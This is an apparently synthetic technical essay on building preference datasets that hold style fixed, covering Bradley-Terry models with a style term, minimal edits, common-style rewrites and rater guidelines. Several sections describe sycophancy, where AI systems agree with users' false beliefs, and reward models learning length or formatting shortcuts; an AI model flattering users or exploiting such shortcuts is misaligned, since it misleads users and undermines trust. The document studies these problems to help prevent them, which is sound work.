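# Collecting preference pairs that hold style fixed: minimal edits, rewrites and annotator instructions

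## How style gets into preference labels, and three ways to keep it out

Preference data record which of two answers to a prompt a rater judged better. Developers use thousands of these judgments to tune a language model toward answers that people favour. This is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes in three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect preferences and train a second model to predict them, then adjust the first model so that the second one scores its answers highly. Raters react to a whole answer at once, so an answer can win because it is right or because it is long, neatly formatted and friendly, and the label doesn't show which.

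### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The answers usually come from language models, and the rater can be a person or another model.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators read a prompt and two responses, and first graded each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they picked one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote down why. They could mark a pair as having no valid response, but they couldn't choose a tie, because the team wanted them to look hard at small differences. Three to five annotators judged most pairs independently. The team averaged the three verdicts closest together, and discarded pairs where those three still disagreed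 widely or showed almost no preference on average.

After all this work, ordinary training uses very little of it: two texts and the information that one beat the other. A reward model is a language model with a small added layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible over all pairs:

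loss = −log sigmoid(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

Here sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the rejected answer scores higher, and it shrinks toward zero as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. After the reward model is trained, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

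*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that drops the separate reward model. The loss has the same form, but an answer's score is now a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model before training. Lowering the loss therefore directly raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

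Neither loss takes the rater's reasons as input. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a credit assignment problem. Two answers differ in many ways, some of them irrelevant to the preference, and the model has to learn from the labels alone which differences mattered. If the chosen answers are mostly longer, the model can learn to favor length.

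Both losses rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B)

If two answers are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 gives the stronger answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. So the model describes a rater who usually picks the stronger answer but sometimes picks the weaker one, more often when the two are close. The model doesn't define strength, so an answer's style can count toward it.

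### The Great Wall example

Suppose a user writes that they have always believed the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. The belief is false. NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005) states that the Wall is not visible from the Moon and is generally not visible to the unaided eye even from low Earth orbit.

Answer A agrees that the Wall is visible from the Moon. It congratulates the user on knowing a fascinating fact, then explains at length, under several headings, how the Wall's size makes it stand out from that distance. Answer B says in one curt sentence that the Wall is not visible from the Moon.

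The substance of an answer is what it claims, advises or does, including its facts, reasoning, completeness and compliance with the request. Style covers features that could change while the substance stays the same, such as padding, formatting, warmth and fluency. In this pair, A's agreement with the user's belief is substance because it is a claim about the world. A's friendliness is style because a writer could be just as warm while telling the user that the belief is a myth.

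Lambert compares two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day, one blunt and one supportive. Both give much the same advice, so a rater who prefers the supportive reply has made no mistake. But in the Great Wall pair, the friendlier answer is the false one. Across a whole dataset, the harm comes from a style confound, a style difference that correlates with the preference label, because a model trained on the pairs can learn the style instead of the substance.

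### Adding style to the formula

To separate the two influences, split the gap in strength into two parts:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(dq + b × ds)

The term dq is the difference in substance, positive when A is better. The term ds is the difference in style, positive when A has more of whatever the rater likes. The factor b is the rater's weight on style, so a rater with b = 0 ignores style.

For the Great Wall pair, suppose dq = −1, because A is wrong, and b × ds = 1.5, because A is much more attractive to read. These values are illustrative, not measured. The sum is 0.5, and sigmoid(0.5) is 0.62, so the rater would pick the wrong answer 62% of the time. If the two answers had the same style, ds would be 0, the sum would be −1, and the rater would pick the wrong answer 27% of the time. If the rater cared half as much about style, b × ds would be 0.75, the sum would be −0.25, and the rater would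 pick the wrong answer 44% of the time.

Even when style has no effect, then, the rater errs in about a quarter of cases. Those errors are ordinary noise, which more raters can reduce. Adding raters doesn't reduce errors caused by a shared taste in style, because averaging cancels errors that differ from rater to rater but amplifies a taste they share. If five raters with these same values vote independently on the original pair, the majority picks the wrong answer about 72% of the time, which is worse than one rater alone. With ds = 0, the majority is wrong only about 12% of the time. Agreement among raters therefore doesn't prove that they agreed about substance.

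A form without a tie option makes the problem worse. When two answers are equally good in substance, dq is 0, but the rater still has to pick one. With b × ds = 1.5, the more attractive answer then wins 82% of the time, and the dataset records a preference based only on style.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added a style term of this kind to the ranking of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applies the same form to votes from a French government arena. Both replace dq with a fixed strength for each model and build ds from countable features such as length, headers, lists and bold text. The size of a style difference depends on how these features are counted. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, so a gap of 20 tokens comes to about 0.02 between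 answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and about 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

Leaderboards use the term to correct a ranking after voting. They estimate the weights from the votes, then rank the models as if style had been equal. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) puts the idea as a question: "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" Leaderboards answer it by calculating the case ds = 0. This doesn't change the individual labels, so anyone who trains a model on the pairs still uses a dataset in which answer A won.

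Zilinskas and colleagues also point to a weakness in any such split. A longer answer may be more complete, so correcting for length can remove real information about quality along with the bias. In the formula, part of what was attributed to b × ds would then belong in dq. Any remedy therefore requires first deciding which features count as style.

### Changing the answers or changing the raters

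A collector who wants to prevent the problem, and not correct for it afterwards, can work on ds or on b.

Two remedies reduce ds by changing the answers. In a minimal edit, a reviser (a person or a model) takes one answer and changes the targeted substance and as little else as possible. For example, the reviser would correct A to say that the Wall is not visible, while keeping its length, friendly tone and headings. The corrected A then replaces B in the pair. The second remedy, the common-style rewrite, puts both original answers through the same rewriting step. A and B might each become one plain paragraph of similar length, with the false claim still in A and the true claim still in B.

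Discount instructions are meant to reduce b, the weight raters give to style. Raters see A and B exactly as the models wrote them, with a guideline that tells them to give tone, length or formatting little or no weight. If the guideline works, it changes only how raters weigh the pair.

The two approaches differ in several ways in practice, even though a zero in either factor makes the product b × ds zero.

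If ds really is zero, b has no effect on the label, whether raters love headings or hate them, and whether or not they know it. Lowering b depends on each rater's cooperation and self-control, and on whether the guideline names the right feature. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the preferences they are instructed to apply or their own values. An instruction also seems unlikely to bring b all the way to zero. In the example, halving b still leaves the wrong answer with 44% of the wins, compared with 27% if style were equal.

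Changing the answers can damage dq, a risk that instructions avoid. If a rewrite makes B's flat denial vaguer, the true answer becomes less clearly true. If dq shrinks from −1 to −0.5 while ds goes to zero, the wrong answer wins 38% of the time. A rewrite can also produce that 38% by removing only part of the style difference. Style is a bundle of features, each with its own weight and difference, and the 1.5 in the example might consist of 0.8 for length, 0.2 for headings and 0.5 for warmth. A rewrite that equalizes length and headings but keeps A warmer than B leaves 0.5 of the style term. With dq still at −1, the wrong answer again wins 38% of the time. A collector who looks only at how often the wrong answer wins can't tell these two failures apart, but they need opposite repairs, because the first rewrite changed too much and the second too little.

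The approaches also differ in what they leave in the data. Suppose raters with b = 0 label a large set of pairs perfectly on substance. If the models that write better answers also write longer ones, chosen answers will still be longer on average, and a model in training can still learn length as a shortcut. Matching style within each pair also removes this confound, but instructions can't, because it is in the answers before raters see them.

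With minimal edits, collectors often don't need a rater to compare the two answers. If a reviser has just corrected a false claim, the collector can label the corrected answer as chosen. Labelling by construction in this way removes b, but ds still matters. If revisers habitually make answers a little longer as they correct them, the chosen answers will tend to be longer throughout the dataset, even though no rater favoured length.

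### What a remedy would have to show

The formula gives a reason not to judge a remedy by how often the labels pick the better answer. The table shows how often answer A wins under three conditions, with the same illustrative values as before. A is the more attractive answer in every row, but the rows differ in whether its substance is worse, equal or better.

| Substance of the attractive answer A | Untreated (b × ds = 1.5) | Weight on style halved | Style difference removed |
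|---|---|---|---|
| Worse (dq = −1, the Great Wall pair) | 62% | 44% | 27% |
| Equal (dq = 0) | 82% | 68% | 50% |
| Better (dq = 1) | 92% | 85% | 73% |

In the last row, the untreated rater is correct 92% of the time and both remedies appear to do harm, because the rater's taste in style happens to match the correct label. A dataset with many such pairs would make a style-driven rater look reliable, and a collector who checked only overall accuracy might discard a remedy that worked.

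The middle row gives a cleaner test because the two answers in a style-only pair have the same substance, so a rater who disregards style should choose each about half the time. The distance from 50% indicates how much style preference a remedy has failed to remove. A result below 50% would also be a failure, since raters who have heard too much about padding may start to penalize every long answer, including those that are long because the question needed it.

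A rater who flips a coin would pass that test, so the labels also have to respond to substance, both on pairs where the attractive answer is worse and on pairs where it is better. Minimal edits and rewrites require an earlier check of the texts themselves, to see whether the intended difference in substance survived and whether anything else changed. This check matters more when the labels are set by how the pairs were constructed, because there are no votes to examine.

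Clean labels are not enough, because the trained model will have to handle answers in every style, including combinations that were not in the treated data. The reward model or DPO-trained model must also do well on the same tests, compared with one trained on the same prompts without the remedy.

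## Deciding which features to hold fixed

A collector has to decide which features count as style and which as substance before collection starts, because revisers, rewriting prompts and rater guidelines all depend on that decision. A collector who decides after seeing the labels can also keep changing the definition until the results look good.

### Testing each feature

One workable test is to change only the feature in question, then list every claim, recommendation and degree of certainty in both versions of the answer. If the lists match and both versions still do what the user asked, the feature was style in that answer. It may be substance in the next one, so each feature needs a rule for when to treat it as style, not just a label.

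Length needs the most care. Adding "people have wondered about this for generations" to the curt Great Wall answer only makes it longer, while adding that the Wall, though long, is only a few metres wide gives the user substance, because it explains why nobody can see it from the Moon. It is easy to add substance by accident when padding an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates padding with a sentence on the benefits of exercise, but the padded version also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, neither of which was in the original. The feature to hold fixed is therefore padding, not word count. In some fields, including legal work, longer answers also tend to be better.

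Markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) is style when the user asked a plain question and the text would mean the same without it, but substance when the user asked for a table or a program has to read the output. In their labeling prompt for lists, Bharadwaj and colleagues sensibly ask whether the query explicitly or implicitly calls for a list before asking whether each answer is one.

Jargon counts as style if a plain word would mean the same thing to the same reader. A technical term counts as substance if it is more exact than any plain word. Plain words also count as substance when the user has asked for an explanation a child could follow.

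Assertiveness and hedging need separate rules because hedges more often change the claim. "Absolutely, without a doubt, the Wall is not visible from the Moon" makes the same claim as the flat denial. The added emphasis is style, though it can make an answer seem more accurate than it is. NASA's wording was that the Wall is generally not visible to the unaided eye from low Earth orbit, and deleting "generally" would make that claim stronger. "The Wall probably isn't visible from the Moon" expresses doubt that the facts don't support. Both hedges are substance, although only NASA's is accurate. The only hedges that belong under style are stock phrases that don't change the reader's confidence, such as "it is worth noting that".

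Warmth is usually style, except where the user asked for comfort or for a kind message to send to someone else. Flattery is harder to classify. "What a fun thing to be curious about" is style, because it can open a true answer or a false one. But answer A congratulates the user on *knowing* a fascinating fact, which implies that the fact is true, so a reviser who corrects the claim and keeps the compliment leaves part of the error in place. Praise is also substance when it is the judgment the user asked for, as when someone asks whether an essay is ready to submit and is told that it is excellent.

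### Tone and agreement

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. It often arrives in a warm tone, which makes it tempting to treat as one more style to even out. Four versions of the Great Wall answer separate the two:

| | Agrees with the user | Corrects the user |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "What a fun thing to be curious about! Yes, the Wall is visible from the Moon." | "What a fun thing to be curious about! It's a myth, though: the Wall isn't visible from the Moon." |
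| Curt | "Yes, it is visible." | "No, it is not visible." |

The original pair sets a warm agreement against a curt correction, so a taste for warmth and a taste for agreement both favor A. Rewriting both answers in a warm tone gives the top row of the table, which removes the effect of warmth but not of agreement. Suppose the rater's taste for agreement adds 0.7 to A's side (also an invented value). With all style equal, the sum is −1 + 0.7 = −0.3, and the false answer wins 43% of the time, up from 27% without that taste. A rater who believes the myth would choose the false answer even more often, because it looks correct to that rater.

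When a user states a belief, the label has to rest on a checked fact, and matching the tone of the answers more closely won't replace that check. The collector also shouldn't simply mark agreement as bad. If every prompt in the dataset contains a false belief, every chosen answer contradicts the user, and a model can learn to contradict people. The prompts should include users who are right. For example, if a user writes that the Great Wall of China *isn't* visible from the Moon, the chosen answer should agree.

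*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) traced this problem to preference data. The paper reports sycophancy in five AI assistants and looks for a cause in existing human preference data. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences also sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

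*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) later measured tone and agreement separately. It had a language model mark which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, for 40 traits, and compared the marks with the human choices. In MultiPref, a dataset labeled by both expert and non-expert annotators, the more polite answer won about 70% of the time, while an answer that agreed with a mistaken user won only about 32%. In votes from Chatbot Arena, politeness made no difference, and answers that agreed with a mistaken user won about 65% of the time. (These percentages are converted from the paper's scores for how well the model's marks matched the human choices.) The results for agreeing with a mistaken user are less reliable, since only 2% of MultiPref pairs and 5% of Arena pairs differed in this way, and a model decided when the user was wrong. Still, a collector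 who has measured raters' preference for politeness can't infer their preference for agreement from it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested sycophancy, but they told the rewriting model to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language, which changes tone and agreement together. Human raters chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. The human result could mean that raters were indifferent, but it could equally mean that they liked the warmer tone and disliked the agreement.

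### Style preferences before any remedy

For the other features, which are length, structure (list-like formatting) and jargon, the same study comes close to the style-only pairs a collector would want. GPT-4o answered 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, then rewrote each answer to add the feature. Rewriting also changes other things, so comparing the rewrite with the original would not have isolated the feature. The team instead had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites.

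Three people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, judged each pair. They could choose a tie, and the majority decided. They were asked to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" and to justify each choice, but were not told to discount style.

The raters preferred the longer version in 33.7% of cases and the version with more jargon in 20.9%. Reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and the raters chose it about as often. The structure result may be unreliable, because the appendix prints the prompt for removing agreeable language where the prompt for removing structure should be. This may be a copying error, but if the team used that prompt, they didn't make the comparison they intended.

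Each figure is based on about 90 pairs, excluding ties and three-way splits, so sampling error alone is around eight to ten points either way for length and jargon. The published agreement rates also imply that all three raters chose the same version in only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with about 42% of the structure pairs. Raters seem to share a preference for structure, so adding more raters would probably amplify it.

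Unlike the human raters, the reward models usually chose the padded version (60.1% of the time), and they chose the jargon version almost half the time (47.5%). Both rates differ from the human raters' by more than 26 points. Averaged over all five features in the study, including vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness, that majority came from three of the paper's authors, because the questions needed specialist knowledge. Vagueness is also a matter of substance, since a vague answer makes fewer definite claims. A collector who uses a model as the rater can't assume that it will penalize padding as people do.

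Results for the same features differ in ordinary preference data. In a sample of the data used to train those reward models, answers with jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it. The most likely explanation is that jargon usually comes with qualities raters want, such as expertise, and that the rewrites removed those qualities. The same is probably true of length. Longer answers win in all three human datasets that Findeis and colleagues examined: MultiPref, Arena and PRISM (conversations on controversial and value-laden topics).

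The paper's main tables report each trait's *strength*, which is its *relevance* multiplied by *Cohen's kappa*. Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait than the other. Kappa measures how far the human choice agrees with the trait beyond chance. Here it is 0 if the answer with more of the trait wins half the time and 1 if that answer always wins. A low strength can therefore mean that raters don't care about a trait or that the answers rarely differ in it. Bold and italic text has a strength of 0.17 in MultiPref, 0.08 in Arena and 0.01 in PRISM. The PRISM figure is low because only 2% of pairs differed in bold or italics. In those pairs, the answer with more of it won about two times in three.

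The table below converts kappa into a win rate, with relevance in brackets.

| Answer that … | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 68% (96%) | 58% (96%) | 64% (94%) |
| has more structured formatting | 75% (47%) | 62% (71%) | 73% (20%) |
| has a friendlier tone | 71% (30%) | 53% (36%) | 62% (41%) |
| makes more confident statements | 65% (22%) | 62% (43%) | 61% (44%) |
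| acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | 53% (14%) | 41% (27%) | 48% (36%) |
| compliments the user's question | 74% (14%) | 57% (17%) | 58% (7%) |

Confidence predicts preference about equally well in every dataset, while friendliness predicts it strongly in MultiPref and hardly at all in Arena. The prompts, answers and raters all differ between the datasets, so the table can't show which of them is responsible. The win rates also aren't estimates of b, because a more verbose answer may also have been more complete. Because the win rates vary between datasets, a collector should run a pilot on the intended prompts and raters instead of borrowing a list of biases from another dataset. The row on uncertainty matters most for the border drawn above, because Arena voters tended to reject the answer that admitted more doubt, and a model trained on their votes could learn to drop warranted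 hedges.

In MultiPref, expert annotators also favored verbosity, though somewhat less than non-experts did (strengths of 0.30 and 0.32 against 0.37). In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 blind comparisons that more than 700 clinicians made between answers to clinical questions, and found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones.

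Clinicians there gave failing marks for accuracy in 49.6% of their ratings of long answers and 24.1% of their ratings of short ones. Hard cases may explain part of the gap, since failures also rose with the length of the case description and the models didn't all face the same cases. But the clinicians did consider accuracy when choosing between answers. In 5,168 comparisons where the same clinician had also scored both answers, they chose the one they had scored as less accurate only 2.1% of the time. In about another 37%, the two answers had the same accuracy score, so the choice had to depend on something else.

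Elhassan and colleagues predicted the votes from two groups of features. Length, clarity and completeness predicted them slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit where 0 means no improvement over a model without features). They call the first group "surface" features, but a complete answer has more substance than an incomplete one, so the result doesn't measure style. All the features together, including refusals and referrals to other care, reached 0.731, far less than the sum of the two groups' scores. The two groups overlap in much of what they predict, so the votes can't be divided neatly between them.

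### What to fix and what to leave

Not every feature that passes the test for style needs to be held fixed. Each extra feature in an edit or rewrite adds another chance of an off-target change, and holding it fixed has little benefit if the answers seldom differ in that feature or if it isn't associated with the label. A pilot can check both conditions, using relevance for the first and kappa for the second.

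Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs whose rejected answers had the unwanted feature added. For jargon, the models' disagreement with human raters fell by 17 points. For structure, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That rise is within sampling error, but the models had already matched the raters on structure, so the training had no excess preference to correct.

In the table, "fix" means giving both answers the same amount of the feature, "leave free" means letting it vary, and "substance" means a difference in it should count toward the label.

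| Feature | Decision | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Length from padding | Fix | Match the padding, not the word count |
| Length from added information | Substance | Let the fuller answer stay longer; count the information only if it is correct and useful |
| Markdown nobody asked for | Fix | Use one layout for both answers |
| Format the user asked for or needs | Substance | Count a missing table or broken list against the answer |
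| Jargon | Leave free | Fix it if a pilot links it to the label; treat it as substance where exactness or the reader's understanding depends on it |
| Warmth | Fix | Use the same tone whether the answer agrees or corrects, unless the user asked for comfort |
| Assertive delivery | Fix | Match emphasis that leaves the stated certainty unchanged |
| Hedging that changes the stated certainty | Substance | Keep it where the doubt is real; count it as an error where it isn't |
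| Stock disclaimers | Fix | Remove them from both answers |
| Flattery | Fix | Remove it from both answers; treat praise as substance if it endorses a claim or gives a judgment the user requested |
| Agreement with the user | Substance | Check whether the user is right, and include prompts where the user is |

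## Having people correct one answer

After deciding which features to hold fixed, a collector can do so most directly by having a person make a minimal edit to one answer. Whatever the editor leaves unchanged is identical in both answers, so a model can't use it to tell the chosen answer from the rejected one.

### Correcting answer A and corrupting answer B

The procedure takes five steps:

1. The collector picks an answer with a fault that someone can state and verify, such as a false claim.
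2. A reviewer marks every segment that contains the fault or depends on it.
3. An editor rewrites those segments and nothing else.
4. Another person checks the new text against the facts.
5. The collector stores the original as rejected and the correction as chosen.

In the Great Wall example, the compliment and every section of answer A depend on the false claim, so the editor has to replace many of the sentences while keeping A's style. The editor can replace the compliment with "What a fun thing to be curious about!" and use the sections to explain why the Wall is too narrow to see from the Moon.

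People can also start from a good answer and add an error. For example, deleting "not" from answer B makes it false but leaves it just as curt.

| Edit | Chosen | Rejected | Style of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct A | A after the edit | A as the model wrote it | Warm, long, with headings |
| Corrupt B | B as the model wrote it | B after the edit | One curt sentence |

A dataset needs both corrections and corruptions. If editors only make corrections, every chosen answer has been edited and every rejected answer is raw model output. Editors leave traces, such as a human turn of phrase or a tighter sentence, and a model can learn to reward those traces. If editors also introduce errors into good answers, the same traces appear in rejected answers.

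This balancing works only for traces that editors leave both when they correct an answer and when they corrupt one. If they add a reason when correcting and drop a detail when corrupting, the chosen answer is longer in both kinds of pair, and mixing them doesn't help. The word "not" causes a similar problem because it appears in the chosen answer of both Great Wall pairs, so the dataset also needs questions to which the true answer is yes.

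Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models only on corrections. Each training pair contained a paragraph by a language model and a professional writer's edit of it, with the edit labelled as better. On a test set that paired human text with AI text, their best model scored the human text higher 99.8% of the time. On a set of crowd votes between AI answers, it agreed with the votes 51% of the time, which is about chance. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text that isn't built to judge quality, scored 100% and 48.4% on the same two sets.

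The model had learned to do more than recognize human writing, despite that result. On pairs where people had written both texts, it was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the detector. The crowd votes were also hard to predict, and no system tested reached 60% on them. Still, edited text always won in the training pairs, so they did not train the model to separate good writing from signs of a human editor.

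### The method's origin in text classification

The method comes from work on classifiers, models that sort texts into categories. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, gave crowd workers 2,500 film reviews, half positive and half negative. The workers had to edit each review to reverse its verdict, keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2% because the verdict hadn't changed or the text was spam.

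They then trained a small neural network to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The table gives its accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on original reviews | Tested on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

Genre helps explain the pattern. If most horror films in the original data got bad reviews, a classifier can treat the word "horror" as a sign of a bad review. Those same reviews are positive in the revised data, so a classifier trained only on revisions learns the opposite shortcut. When the training data includes both versions, the word no longer predicts whether a review is good or bad. BERT, a larger model already trained on a lot of text, performed better on the revised reviews.

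A preference pair always contains both the original answer and the edited one, so a model trained on such pairs can't learn shortcuts based on topic. It can still learn from traces of the editing, so the direction of the edits matters more for preference data than it did for film reviews.

Later studies were less encouraging about robustness. *Learning the Difference* had also covered natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) studied the same task. Adding edited examples improved results on unfamiliar data, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples improved them just as much. Edited examples could also make models worse on a set of challenge examples.

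Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced the mixed results to a lack of variety in the edits. Editors change only some of the valid signs of a category, and training on the edits can keep a model from learning the rest. The edits can also strengthen misleading correlations already in the data.

Two attempts to add variety had some success. *CORE* (2022) showed editors retrieved sentences to borrow words from, and the editors relied less on easy tricks such as negation and antonyms. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) had a model make larger and looser changes, and in some settings classifiers learned more from these than from human edits.

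These results are for classifiers. Reward models or DPO might behave differently, but the problem of variety seems likely to carry over. If editors only correct names and dates, the pairs won't teach a model to notice a missing step in an argument. Looser edits would add variety but also reintroduce style differences. It is safer to keep each edit small, spread the edits over many kinds of fault, and mix the edited pairs with ordinary ones.

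### RLHF-V and image descriptions

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, brought human corrections to models that answer questions about images. These models often hallucinate, which means that they describe things the image doesn't show. The paper splits the difference between a preferred answer and an inferior one into three parts:

Y = Yp + Ys + Yn

Yp is the behavior people prefer, such as being truthful about the image. Ys is non-robust bias, a shallow difference that correlates with the label but is unrelated to human judgment, such as certain words appearing more often in preferred answers. Yn is linguistic variance, the random differences between two ways of saying the same thing.

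Yp corresponds to dq in the earlier formula, and Ys is a style confound. Yn favors neither answer, so it has no counterpart in the formula, but it slows learning because a model needs more pairs to distinguish the preferred behavior from the rewording. When annotators rank two separately written answers, the labels mix all three parts, while correcting one answer should leave little except Yp.

Correcting also spares annotators a difficult judgment. Two long descriptions of an image may each be right about some things and wrong about others, and annotators often disagree about which is better overall. A correction also supplies the right answer, which a ranking doesn't do even when annotators agree.

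The team used about 1,400 prompts, some from an existing dataset and some written by GPT-4, and had an image model called Muffin answer them. Annotators corrected the hallucinated segments directly in the text. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, and attributes, actions and other details for the rest. The team trained Muffin on the pairs with a version of DPO that gives corrected segments extra weight.

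Human annotators then looked for hallucinations in 146 answers from each model. The number of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 49 (33.6%) to 32 (21.9%), which is the 34.8% reduction given in the paper's abstract. The share with a hallucination of any kind fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a smaller relative reduction.

The corrections probably account for only about half of that broader fall. The team had also tuned the model on VQAv2, a dataset of image questions with human answers, and a version with only this tuning was already down to 65.1%. But the tuning did not improve the figure for objects (34.3%), so the corrections more likely caused the drop there.

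Helpfulness held up fairly well, though not on every measure. With GPT-4 as the judge, the score for conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1, while detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning fell from 97.7 to 91.6.

To compare corrections with rankings, the team also trained a model on 2,200 ranked pairs from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. Training on just 200 corrected pairs gave a comparable hallucination rate. However, the two datasets came from different projects, so they may have differed in more than the type of label.

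Training another image model, LLaVA, on the same data lowered its hallucination rate by 5.9% in relative terms, a much smaller gain than Muffin's, possibly because the corrections addressed Muffin's mistakes and not LLaVA's. The team also applied the method to stronger base models and built OmniLMM-12B. On a standard test, 4.5% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated, compared with 7.5% for the original RLHF-V model. The stronger base may explain much of that improvement.

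Yu and colleagues argue that correction excludes Ys and Yn. But their description of the data gives answer lengths only after correction, so readers can't tell from it whether annotators also made the answers longer or shorter.

### How much style gets into the edits

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does report length before and after editing. The team recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Annotators first wrote two to ten sentences of feedback on each answer. As in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the team kept the three closest judgments. It passed that feedback to other annotators, who used it to edit the answer and then summarized their changes. The feedback could concern style as well as substance, so these are not strictly minimal edits.

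| Type of task | Average length before (characters) | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1,715 | +34 |
| Science and technology | 1,609 | −28 |
| Coding | 2,244 | +782 |
| Multilingual | 1,141 | −91 |

The edits made coding answers about 35% longer on average but barely changed the average length of other answers. Editors of code probably inserted comments and explanations or made the program handle more cases, and some of that is substantive. The feedback guidelines also included a question about whether the code had enough comments, which may have encouraged longer answers. A collector who used these edits as chosen answers and the originals as rejected ones would teach a model that longer coding answers are better.

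Some editors had ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. The team had those tasks redone, which left 3,274 answers with both a "bad" and a "good" edit. The bad edits were meant to improve the answers, so they aren't deliberate corruptions. They shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while the good edits lengthened them by 33.

Wang and colleagues attribute the shortening to incentives, because deleting text is easier than writing it. When they inspected cases where editors and feedback writers disagreed, the feedback writers were right much more often. Editors had a reason to overlook problems that would take much work to fix.

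When the good edit is the chosen answer and the bad edit the rejected one, the chosen answer is about 155 characters longer on average, although nobody asked for longer answers. This makes length a style confound. Individual edits also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 727 characters for good edits, so many pairs differ substantially in length even where the average difference is small.

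In one of the paper's examples, both edits made changes that the feedback hadn't asked for. The feedback, on an answer about destination weddings, criticized a generic item on "unique experiences". The good edit removed that item and kept the rest of the wording. The bad edit also removed it, but cut an item on the local economy and added advice on prices and legal paperwork. Both edits changed the hyphens in a list to asterisks, which the feedback hadn't mentioned. This trivial change would make asterisks predict the label if it occurred throughout a dataset.

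Edits by professional writers show the opposite problem, in which changes to style also alter substance. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 model-written paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction. They were trying to improve the style by removing clichés, ornate language and needless explanation. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* later took its training pairs from these edits.

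About 30% of the edits that weren't deletions changed the meaning, according to an automatic similarity measure with a cutoff the paper calls fuzzy. One writer replaced a vague phrase about unsaid words with the detail that a character hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black. That may well improve a story, but a similar change to a factual answer would add a claim nobody had checked.

Editors also differ in how much they change. Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, and one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph while the others averaged 6.0 and 6.3. The crowd workers who revised film reviews agreed even less about where to edit. Two workers' changes to the same review overlapped by 25.5% on average, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. A long answer rarely has one obvious minimal edit, so a collector can't expect editors to find it without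 marked segments.

### When an edit goes wrong

An editor who is fixing a false claim may also smooth a clumsy sentence or add a helpful detail. Added detail can do harm even when it is accurate. When the RLHF-V team fine-tuned their model on 1,200 richer image descriptions written by the stronger model GPT-4V, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They concluded that the model had learned to give more detail than it could reliably see. This experiment didn't use preference pairs, but it is a good reason to keep editors from adding detail while they correct an answer.

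The check starts with software that lists every difference between the two versions. A second person marks each change as necessary or unnecessary for the repair, and the editor undoes the unnecessary ones. The collector then compares chosen and rejected answers on length, formatting and warmth. This is done separately for each editor and each direction of editing, because an average over the whole dataset could hide one editor who always adds text and another who always cuts it.

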